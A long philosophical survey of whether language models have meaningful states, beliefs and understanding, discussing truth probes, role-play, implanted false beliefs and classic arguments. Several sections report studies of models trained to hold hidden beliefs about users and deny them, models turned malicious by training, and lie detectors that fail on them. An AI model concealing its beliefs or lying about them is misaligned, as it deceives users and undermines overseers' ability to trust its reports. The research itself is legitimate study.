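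Judges can reward only what they believe to be true, so if they all believed the myth about the Great Wall, the training would reinforce it. Hofweber and colleagues mention this difficulty and leave it open. The frog presents a similar problem, since its ancestors also responded to how things looked, and an appeal to selection can answer both in the same way. If the developers adopted the judges' preferences because these were usually a good guide to the truth, a shared mistake is a failure of the process and doesn't change its aim. If the developers only wanted answers that people would like, it is much less plausible that the training selected for truth.

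Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that this later training is too minor to give a model's states content they would otherwise lack. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive after pre-training, which made people wonder whether they meant anything. He also imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. It would presumably learn to predict that language very well, so success at prediction doesn't show any connection to the world. Grindrod concludes that we should look for meaning in the language a model uses, which had meaning before the model learned it, rather than in the model's internal states.

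I don't think the size of the later training matters as much as Grindrod suggests, because a small change can give something a new function. A stone becomes a doorstop when somebody starts using it as one. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say in their 2026 post that later training has become much more important to what models can do. But their argument doesn't let us infer that a particular state is answerable to the facts just because developers trained the model to be truthful. Rewarding accurate answers about medicine gives a function to the states that helped to produce those answers, but it may not give one to a state that tracks the gender of surgeons in short stories.

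For a surgeon in a short story, the difference hardly matters, since the text is all there is to be right or wrong about. It matters if a newspaper mistakenly describes the real Dr Okafor as a man, and a model given the article has a state that reads "male". The state fits the text but not Dr Okafor. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the state would be false, but in a purely pre-trained model that wouldn't be a failure. On a strict selection theory, a state that training selected only for fitting text isn't about Dr Okafor, so it isn't false about her. The two views would agree that the state had failed only if training had selected it for its accuracy about people.

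### Content as a gloss

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may have "alien" contents that match no human concept. The surgeon state might track a mixture of job, tone and sentence structure that was useful for prediction, with "male" only the nearest word we have for it. "Male" would then be a mistranslation on a theory that derives content from history, but the mismatch is less of a problem on Frances Egan's view.

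In *How to Think About Mental Content* (2014), Egan distinguishes the calculation a mechanism performs from the everyday content we give its states. One of her examples is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage calculates where the brightness of an image changes sharply. The theory specifies this calculation mathematically. We say the resulting states represent the edges of objects because sharp changes in brightness often occur at edges in our surroundings, and because we want to explain how people see objects. Egan calls this description a gloss. If such changes usually came from shadows, the mechanism would perform the same calculation, but we would give its states a different gloss.

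On this view, the frog's state has no hidden content for us to discover, and different descriptions of what it represents can be good for different purposes. Someone who wants to know how frogs feed may say that it represents food, while someone studying the nerve cells may say that it represents small, dark, moving things.

The contrast between a meaningful state and a mere state of the system then becomes much less sharp. Both have causes and effects, and we can describe both mathematically. A state is meaningful when we can explain its role better by relating it to something outside the mechanism, not because it has some further property. For example, saying that a state in Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the opponent lets us predict how changing that state will affect the network's moves in positions we have never tried, whereas saying that a gun's firing pin represents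 the trigger explains nothing new.

A gloss isn't arbitrary, since it has to fit what the state responds to and what it does. But several glosses may fit, and the state can be wrong under one and right under another. In our agreement example, the state was wrong under the gloss "plural subject" but right under the longer description. We reject the longer description because it doesn't help explain why the model chose a bad verb. Egan can also treat Swamp LLM and its trained twin alike, since the same gloss explains the same behaviour in both.

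Critics of this approach ask where the explainer's own thoughts get their content. If those thoughts too have content only because somebody finds it useful to describe them that way, we seem to need another explainer, and so on. This is a serious objection to a theory of human minds, but it has less force for a network, because the people who study the network can provide the gloss, whatever gives their own thoughts content. The drawback is that the network's states are then wrong only by a standard those people bring to them.

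That is probably enough for someone trying to find out why a model wrote "he". They can say that the state should match the surgeon in the story, find the cases where it doesn't, and check whether correcting the state corrects the pronoun. Someone who claims that the model itself has made a mistake, whether or not anybody interprets it, needs more than a useful interpretation. They have to show that something in the model's history, or in how it now corrects itself, makes the state right or wrong about the surgeon.

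## Telling thinking and assuming from merely storing information

Suppose a story says that Carla fills a cup with coffee and leaves the room, and that Bob then replaces the coffee with tea. To answer questions about the story, a model has to represent both "the cup contains coffee", to say what Carla expects, and "the cup contains tea", to say what she will taste. Both states can carry information, the model can use both, and either could be wrong, but if the model believes one of them, it is the one about tea.

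Stored content becomes a belief when the system treats it as true. The model should draw on the content about tea whenever the drink matters, but it needs the content about coffee only for questions about Carla's state of mind. A system can also take other attitudes to the same content. Someone can believe that a door is locked, want it to be locked, or suppose it is locked in order to work out what would follow, and will act differently in each case.

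The word "thinks" covers two kinds of state. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and philosophers call this a dispositional belief. A judgement someone is making now is occurrent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network would encode dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activation states. "The model thinks the cup contains tea" is normally a claim about an occurrent state, so it can be false even if the weights would let the model work this out when asked.

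### Four conditions for a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something inside a model that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four conditions for treating it as a representation of belief:

- Accuracy: the marks should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know. We can test this with settled facts, such as which country Paris is in, but not with claims about free will or the economy in 2050.
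- Coherence: the marks should fit together. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either as false. We test this by rewording, negating and combining sentences, and we don't need to know which of them are true.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the marks should work for every subject. We can train a probe on sentences about cities and test it on sentences about plants.
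- Use: the model should rely on the marks to decide what to write. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. If we shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should choose something else, perhaps the newspaper.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. A state that marks sentences as "true and easy to check online" would pass almost any test of accuracy, because researchers have to test with facts that are easy to check. A state that tracks what is true within a novel could be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true in the real world. Use is hard to test because we may not know the model's goal, and a liar and an honest speaker will say different things even though true beliefs are equally useful to both.

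Uniformity is the condition a belief could most plausibly lack. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a state that we had to read differently for every topic would be of little use to us. They accept that a model might track the truth differently for different topics, and would then have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of truth.

### The word "not"

The same two philosophers had already shown, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), that a probe can pass a test of accuracy but fail one of coherence. They rebuilt a method that other researchers had used to read truth from a model's states. They gave LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion weights, thousands of true and false statements on subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and trained probes to tell the true from the false. They then tested the probes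 on scientific facts, which they had left out of the training.

The probes classified 81% to 83% of these statements correctly, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

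A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have classified about 18% of the negated statements correctly, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had got right. The actual figures are between this and chance. The probes were apparently detecting something that usually accompanies truth in affirmative sentences, such as how well "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together, and were only partly affected by the negation.

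This result doesn't show that the model had no beliefs, because the probes might have learned the wrong feature. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that such results depend more on the model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but four quite different kinds of probe showed the same improvement, which suggests that larger models represent truth more consistently.

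The answer also depends on which layer we probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of a model with eight billion weights, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is always wrong. Probes at layers 4 to 10 scored nearly 1 on ordinary statements and nearly 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both. The model seems to register in its early layers whether the city and country match and whether the sentence contains a "not", but to combine the two only in later layers.

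That can't fully explain the 2023 result, because those probes read layers near the end of the network. A weaker model is a more likely explanation, though the probes' training sentences may also have mattered.

Uniformity is still a problem. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these. One trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the model did encode the information, but in a different form. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Even asking the model whether a statement is correct, instead of just presenting it, changed the direction that encoded truth. The models in this study had between two and nine billion weights, and much larger ones might do better.

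A model might also have no view about a statement, which a probe with only two possible answers cannot show. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

### What the flat-earther's model believes

Characters provide a harder test, because a character's beliefs may be coherent, cover many subjects and guide everything the model writes while it plays the part. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instructed models to play one of 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They tested whether truth probes would track the facts or the character's beliefs. They defined the model's own beliefs as what it consistently says as its default assistant when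 it has no reason to lie.

Most existing probes did well at first, but they could have succeeded just by detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed the true answer and the character's answer after the same instruction. With Llama 3.3 70B, the score of a probe that asks the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually rated the character's falsehood as more honest than the true answer.

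Von Klinski and colleagues tested what the probes were detecting by separating truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which follows the instruction but is wrong. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer higher more than half the time, and the exception had ranked answers the wrong way round in the original test. The probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, because models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions.

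The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples with instructions to answer falsely. It scored 0.98 on the characters and 1.00 on the test with brackets. This is a large improvement, but they had designed the training to remove that particular confusion, and others probably remain. With another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for confusions almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the characters.

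The new probe's success suggests that Llama keeps track of the facts while it writes as a flat-earther, representing the flat earth without marking it as true, as a novelist can. But the probe only detects an internal state. To show that Llama believes the earth is round, we would also need evidence that it uses this information, perhaps when a user asks for help booking a flight.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined probes with tests of behaviour. They had models role-play historical figures and chose false statements that each figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's view that an invisible aether carries light. They measured how the model represented each statement on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. They also had the model assert the statement, told it that many experts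 disagree, and recorded whether it continued to defend the statement.

Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a figure's voice made it imitate Darwin convincingly but moved these statements only 0.05 towards true. The model defended them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true both then and now. More thorough character training moved them 0.12 towards true, and the model then defended them 62% of the time.

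Training on bad medical advice had a larger effect. The resulting model became malicious in general, like the model trained on insecure code described earlier. False statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards true. The model defended 56% of the false statements in a wider set and reasoned from 82% of them when answering other questions. The contrast with Darwin suggests that training can either give a model a role to play or change what it takes to be true, though both models assert falsehoods fluently.

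Sturgeon and colleagues warn that either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. A model speaking fluently as Darwin would seem to believe in the aether if we judged only by its answers, while the malicious model defended some falsehoods whose probe scores barely changed. For the historical figures, the two measures agree weakly. As a statement's probe score rises from one standard deviation below the average to one above it, the chance that the model will defend the statement rises from about 7% to 27%.

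### Facts implanted by training

One way to study what a belief looks like in a model is to try to create one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, including that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They measured "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

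They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was to write 20 persuasive prompts and use the most effective. The second was to change selected weights directly. The third was to train the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim was true, together with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then measured depth in three ways:

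- Generality: does the model use the claim where nobody mentions it? They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.
- Robustness: does the claim survive criticism? They told the model that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text that made the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
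- Similarity: do the model's internal states for the claim resemble its states for ordinary truths?

Editing the weights directly consistently produced shallow results. Prompted models used the claims widely but often abandoned them when challenged. Training on documents was the only method that usually made the claims general and robust, and the trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent in the debate. In a similar test with a reasoning model, letting it think for longer made hardly any difference.

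The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text about it. It is hard to say what this model believes about gravity. It may have something like two beliefs that different questions bring up, or a belief in the real law and a habit of calculating with the false one.

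Surprisingly, an ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, in prompted models as well as in those trained on documents. Anyone relying on this probe would have concluded that the prompted models believed the claims, yet these were the models that abandoned them under pressure.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a model playing Darwin still represents Darwin's errors as false. But Slocum and colleagues wrote their prompts to convince the model that a claim was true, whereas the Darwin prompt asked it to play a character. Similarly, telling Gemini that it was Qwen had more effect than asking it to pretend to be Qwen. The two studies also used different probes, so the difference in prompts may explain only part of the conflict.

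Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test, implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searching for any single direction that would separate the false claims from true ones on subjects the probe hadn't seen. They found one for most of the false claims. But among the claims implanted with documents, the probe missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. By this measure, the model represented the missed claims the same way it represents true ones.

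A claim that fails the stricter test may still be a belief. The generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have detected how normal a claim sounded. People also remember surprising facts differently from dull ones, even though they believe both.

Passing these tests shows that an implanted claim is much like the model's ordinary knowledge. Whether the claim is a belief then depends on whether that knowledge consists of beliefs, which the comparison assumes. The tests of generality and robustness are still useful, because they check for much of what we would expect of a person who believed that cakes bake at 450°F.

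### What it is to assume something

An assumption is more specific than a belief. A model assumes something if it relies on it by default, without evidence in the input, and gives it up when given contrary evidence. If a story calls the doctor Robert and the model writes "he", it has inferred the doctor's sex from the text. If it writes "he" even after the story says the doctor is a woman, it has a fixed habit. If one of its internal states encodes "male" but affects nothing it writes, it is only storing information.

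We can test for an assumption with a sentence in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people:

"The doctor phoned the nurse because he was running late."

We ask the model who was running late and record the probability that it answers "the doctor". Then we repeat the question with "she", and again after adding a sentence about the doctor. We invented the figures below to show how to read the results.

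| Sentence added at the start | Pronoun | Probability of "the doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| None | he | 90% |
| None | she | 50% |
| "The doctor is a woman." | he | 5% |
| "The doctor is a vegetarian." | he | 90% |

The 90% in the first row overstates the effect of the pronoun, because people who are running late often phone ahead, which favours the doctor anyway. The odds in the first two rows are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. If the two pronouns have equal and opposite effects, the plot alone gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. "He" then multiplies these odds by three and "she" divides them by three, and this factor of three measures the default.

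The third row shows whether the model gives up the default. We use "he" because once the doctor is a woman, "he" has to be the nurse, while "she" could be either person. A result of 5% means that the model has dropped the default, while 60% would mean that the default often overrides the text. The vegetarian is a control to check that the answer doesn't change just because we added a sentence. We should also try less direct evidence, such as a remark that the doctor went to a girls' school.

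Even these results don't establish that the model assumes the doctor is a man. It might instead assume that the nurse is a woman, which would produce the same answers to the first two questions. We can test this by replacing the nurse with "the visitor". If the difference between "he" and "she" disappears, the assumption was about the nurse.

The model may also be guessing rather than assuming. If most doctors in its training text are men, "he" is more likely to refer to the doctor, and someone forced to choose could pick the doctor without assuming the doctor is a man. We can let the model avoid guessing, for example by asking it to fill in a form about the doctor with the options "male", "female" and "not stated". A model that is only guessing should choose "not stated", while one that assumes the doctor is a man will choose "male".

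Looking inside the network can also help. In the sentence above, the model processes "doctor" before it reaches the pronoun. If a probe can already decode "male" at "doctor", and changing that state changes the answer, the model had defaulted to a male doctor before it reached the pronoun. If the probe finds nothing there, the model may only be matching "he" to the more likely of two nouns when it reaches the pronoun or the question. Its answers would still show a bias, but "the model assumes the doctor is a man" would poorly describe how it produces them.

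Models can also have defaults about the person they are talking to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained some models to take every user to be a woman and others to take every user to be a man, and trained them all to deny having any such idea. One user asked for a French translation of a few sentences about going to a bakery and being pleased with the trip. In French, the endings of some of these words depend on the speaker's sex. The model used the feminine "allée" and "contente", although nothing in the request indicated that the user was a woman. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

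This behaviour could be a trained reflex, so Cooney and colleagues tested the models on tasks unlike those in the training. Their models relied on the trained gender in these new tasks much more often than models other researchers had built for the same purpose. Their models also referred to the user as female or male in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Both findings are good evidence that the models rely on this idea of the user's gender by default. Before calling it an assumption in our sense, we would also have to tell a model something that contradicts it, perhaps that the user is somebody's father, and see whether the French endings change.

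These models also make a good test for probes, because their outputs differ from the information they rely on. Cooney and colleagues tried several lie detectors on 13 models with hidden behaviours of this kind. On ordinary versions of the same models prompted to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities reached median accuracies of 81% to 85%. On the specially trained models, these fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. Another model, given their written reasoning, reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

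To test a detector of hidden beliefs, we need models whose beliefs we already know, and we can only know them if some other method has detected them. This makes it hard to avoid testing only on beliefs that existing methods can find, so a detector that passes may still miss others.

### A log of a model's thoughts

Testing one sentence at a time is slow. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim, thought logging, in which a second system would monitor a model and record its propositional attitudes as they arise. If the model were playing chess, the log might show that it had the goal of winning, judged with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and adopted the goal of making that move.

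Existing methods often identify only which concepts are active in a network, which is not enough for a log. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log also has to include the model's attitude, because it matters a great deal whether the model believes that a war has started or wants one to start.

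Chalmers takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out from them what Karl believes and desires. Nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network are available, but we don't yet have a theory for inferring attitudes such as beliefs and desires from them.

A complete log is also impossible if a model has infinitely many beliefs. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones.

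Current methods have more practical limits. Researchers have found activations in a middle layer of a language model that seem to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. When they changed that layer so that the model said the tower was in Rome, the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The change seems to affect what the model says about the tower without giving it a general belief about where the tower is.

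Researchers who use probes have to decide what to look for, so training a separate probe for each proposition will never reveal a thought that nobody expected. One recent method partly avoids this problem. It first finds the names and countries in a text, then works out which belong together, so it can output the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without having been trained on that fact. It still can't output anything outside its prepared categories.

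*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that a state can meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief, because it might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance. To accept something is to act on it, whether or not one believes it. A doctor who thinks that a patient probably isn't allergic to penicillin may still treat the patient as allergic, because a mistake could be fatal. Like a belief, an acceptance can guide action, fit with other states and occur across many topics.

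Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, while an acceptance may change with the stakes. A probe's reading alone can't show this difference, which is another reason to study behaviour too. But behaviour needs careful interpretation, because the same belief can lead to different actions at different stakes, as in Smolin and Wilder's screening decisions. Suppose a model prescribes penicillin when an allergic reaction would only cause a rash, but another drug when the reaction would be fatal. We would have to check whether its estimate of the chance of an allergy changed, or only the level of risk at which it avoids penicillin.

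Someone building a thought log could also record the internal states in every one of those settings, and the recordings might show that the estimate stayed the same while the prescription changed. But a state counts as an "estimate of the allergy" partly because of what it does in those settings, so we would still need the behaviour to know what we had recorded. The recordings also matter, because without them it would be much harder to tell a model that believes the earth is flat from one that is playing a flat-earther.

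## What understanding requires beyond belief

Suppose a model passes every test for belief. It answers questions about baking as someone would who believed that cakes bake at 350°F, it keeps to this when we challenge it, and researchers have found the internal state that guides its answers. Somebody then says that the model understands baking. They may have reasoned like this:

1. We can predict the system better by attributing beliefs to it than by any other description we can actually use.
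2. If so, the system has those beliefs.
3. Nothing can have a belief without grasping the belief's content.
4. Therefore, the system understands the contents of its beliefs.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises. Almost everyone rejects the first for ELIZA. Representationalists reject the second because they also require an internal state of the right kind. Searle rejects it too, because he thinks successful prediction shows only that a system behaves as if it had beliefs. McCarthy rejected the third for his thermostat.

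The thermostat tests the third premise, that belief requires grasping the content. If the premise is true and a thermostat believes that the room is too cold, then it understands what cold is. McCarthy avoids this result by giving up the premise. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) avoided it by denying that the thermostat believes anything. He wrote that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he thought that a theory which gives beliefs to thermostats refutes itself. Each position is consistent, but we can't take the second premise from McCarthy and the third from Searle. If successful prediction is enough for belief, a thermostat can have beliefs without understanding anything, so the kind of belief that does bring understanding must require more than successful prediction.

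One could object that a thermostat never satisfied the first premise, since its wiring diagram predicts it just as well. A chess program is a fairer test, because we do predict it best by supposing that it believes it would lose a rook if it took the knight. It can work out where a rook can move and how losing one would weaken its position, but it has no information about rooks being pieces of carved wood or people playing chess for fun. If we call this grasping the content, the third premise is true of the chess program, but we can conclude only that it has very little understanding, because the inference can't establish more understanding than we required for belief.

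### The doorman

Perhaps we can attribute understanding without appealing to belief at all. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) object to treating understanding as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Suppose someone carrying a heavy load looks at you and calls out "door!" If you replied "yes, it is", you would show that you understood the word but missed the request. If you took the load instead of opening the door, you would misread the request but understand what the person needed. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish the structural understanding needed to use a word coherently, the referential understanding needed to identify a door, the social understanding needed to work out what a speaker wants, and the performative understanding needed to carry out an instruction. They think that models trained on text have structural understanding, and that it is real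 understanding.

Sahlgren and Carlsson then imagine a robot doorman controlled by a language model trained on images as well as text. It can greet residents, make small talk, open the door, carry packages and call the elevator. When a visitor with a stack of boxes shouts "door!", the robot uses the sight of the boxes to classify the shout as a request for help rather than an attempt to teach it the word, and opens the door. Sahlgren and Carlsson think it would be strange to deny that the robot understood, even if we could describe everything that happened inside it. In their view, we use the word "understanding" for the complexity of such a system, not for an extra ingredient it might lack. They call the question of whether the robot really understood "redundant in most situations", because an ingredient with no effect on behaviour need not concern us.

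People who ask whether the robot doorman understood its visitors are often asking about something that could affect its behaviour, rather than an ingredient that could never make a difference. Suppose the robot has only learned to open the door for people with boxes. If a visitor with an armful of boxes shouts "door!" to warn it that a child is sitting behind the door, the robot will open it and knock the child over. Its behaviour may have been perfect until then, so asking whether it understood earlier visitors was a way of asking what it would do in an untried case. That question is redundant only when we have already tested all the cases that matter.

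### Starting from the answer

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reverse the usual order and infer belief from understanding. They start with what they regard as a simple observation: when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that the answer is Paris. They then connect this understanding to other mental states. In their view, anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers correctly on a topic knows things about it and believes what it knows. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that chooses actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

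The thermostat isn't a counterexample to this argument, because it never answers a question. Cappelen and Dever treat each of these states as evidence for the next, not as part of its definition. A knife in Jones's hand is likewise evidence that he killed the person on the floor, although he could be innocent. They ask what someone could mean by agreeing that Claude correctly answered "Madrid" but denying that it knows the capital of Spain. Teachers make the same inference when they use a test to find out what their students know.

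The argument depends almost entirely on its opening observation. Cappelen and Dever defend this observation by estimating that people detect minds correctly well over 99% of the time. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for something with a mind, and nobody who talks to ELIZA for long remains fooled. Hundreds of millions of people have talked to ChatGPT and judge that it understands them, so they conclude that we should accept this judgment unless we find strong evidence against it.

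People achieved this success rate by judging other people, animals and objects such as refrigerators, none of which had been trained to write what a person would write. Suppose people see a mind in 99% of the things that have one and in 1% of the things that don't. When they see a mind in something, the odds that it has one rise by a factor of 99. But if a mindless system trained on human conversation would convince them 90% of the time, the same judgement about such a system raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 90%, and we can't estimate it from how people judge ordinary objects.

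Cappelen and Dever consider whether people may be detecting something that merely accompanies minds. They doubt it, partly because we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with bodies very unlike ours. But many of those creatures talk, and a language model might talk fluently without having a mind. The network of connections between mental states such as understanding and belief is more persuasive than the observation. It gives people who already accept that a model understands their questions a good reason to accept that it has beliefs, but it gives people who are sure that models have no beliefs an equally good reason to doubt that models understand anything.

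### The man in the room

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that no amount of successful conversation is enough for understanding. Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but people can tell that he didn't, and Schank's program could answer such questions too.

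Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a large supply of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, recognising them only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the incoming symbols "stories" and "questions", and what he hands back "answers". In time, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and the people outside find both sets of answers equally good. Yet he understands only the English stories.

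The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises Searle's reasoning as follows. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese, so running it isn't enough.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes he makes as he works, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Dennett, Block and Fodor all supported some version of this reply. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese.

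That answer assumes that nothing inside Searle could understand what he doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations we need to catch a ball, although we couldn't solve them ourselves. Block and the philosopher David Cole think that if Searle memorised the rules, he would be more like two people in one head. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the reply Searle worked out from the rules might not give his own height.

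These replies show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it, but they give us no reason to think that it does. Searle complained that supporters of the systems reply simply assume that the system understands. Similarly, nobody thinks that the chip doing a language model's arithmetic understands the user's question, but that doesn't settle whether the network running on the chip does.

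Searle would have been equally unimpressed by the doorman. He imagined sitting inside a robot, receiving symbols that, unknown to him, come from a camera, and sending out others that move its arms. He could open the door without knowing that there was a door. But he conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, and even irresistible, to attribute mental states to it as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we should stop once we learned that a program was producing the behaviour. Searle therefore agrees with Cappelen and Dever that such behaviour is evidence of a mind, but they disagree about whether learning how the system works cancels that evidence.

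### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave a newer argument aimed at language models. Two stranded people talk to each other through an underwater cable, which a hyper-intelligent octopus taps. The octopus knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict one person's replies, and it starts to impersonate that person. Small talk goes well until the other person asks how to use some sticks to defend against a bear. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't help. According to Freire and colleagues, the imitation fails when a good reply depends on circumstances that the octopus can't observe. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that, on this view, the size of the system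 makes no difference.

The story combines a prediction that the octopus will fail with an explanation that it has no access to the things words refer to. Sahlgren and Carlsson dispute the prediction. They agree that an octopus which had heard only two people's conversations would be useless to someone facing a bear. But if it had also tapped the transatlantic internet cable for twenty years, it might have a sensible answer, although it still couldn't recognise a bear. Anyone can see that they were right by asking a current chatbot, which has been trained on much of what people have written about bears.

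Cappelen and Dever argue against the explanation in much the same way as in the earlier argument about enriched uranium. People can refer to the logician Kurt Gödel without being able to pick him out from a group, because other people's words connect them to him, and a model trained on those words could inherit the connection. This is a good reply to the claim that a model can't talk about bears, but a weaker one to the claim that it doesn't understand them. Someone who has heard the name "Gödel" in a conversation, and knows nothing else about him, can use it to refer to him while understanding almost nothing about him.

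Cappelen and Dever would prefer to ignore both the octopus and the Chinese room. They think a few theorists' reactions to strange stories count for very little against billions of conversations in which people found that ChatGPT understood them. This may justify ignoring the octopus, whose story tells us little about how current models behave. But it misses the point of the Chinese room, because Searle already stipulated that everyone outside would be convinced, so adding more convinced people doesn't change his story.

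### Termites and Gaudí

Dennett didn't think that the success of the intentional stance showed understanding in any full sense. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks surprisingly similar. Gaudí had drawings, and reasons that he could explain to his builders. There are good reasons for the mound's shape too, but no termite knows them or has a plan of the mound. Dennett called the termites' ability "competence without comprehension". He credited Alan Turing with a similar discovery, that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

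We can predict what a system will do by asking what it has reason to do, even when it doesn't understand those reasons. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch. This explains why gazelles leap, but the gazelle needn't know it. Freire and colleagues describe a related idea from Yildirim and Paul, who credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning that the models have learned connections that support useful predictions but lack the conceptual understanding that people have.

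Unlike Searle, however, Dennett thought that comprehension is itself built out of competences and comes in degrees, so for him the question is which further competences a system has. Gaudí, for example, could explain a design, compare it with another and change it if the ground turned out to be soft. A mathematician who understands a method can also say when it will fail.

Unlike a termite, a language model can usually explain what it is doing. But it also learned to explain from human text, and its explanations may have little to do with what it does. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which models can do something they appear unable to explain. Models that have had only the first stage of training assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, yet appear unable to say which sentences are grammatical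 when asked.

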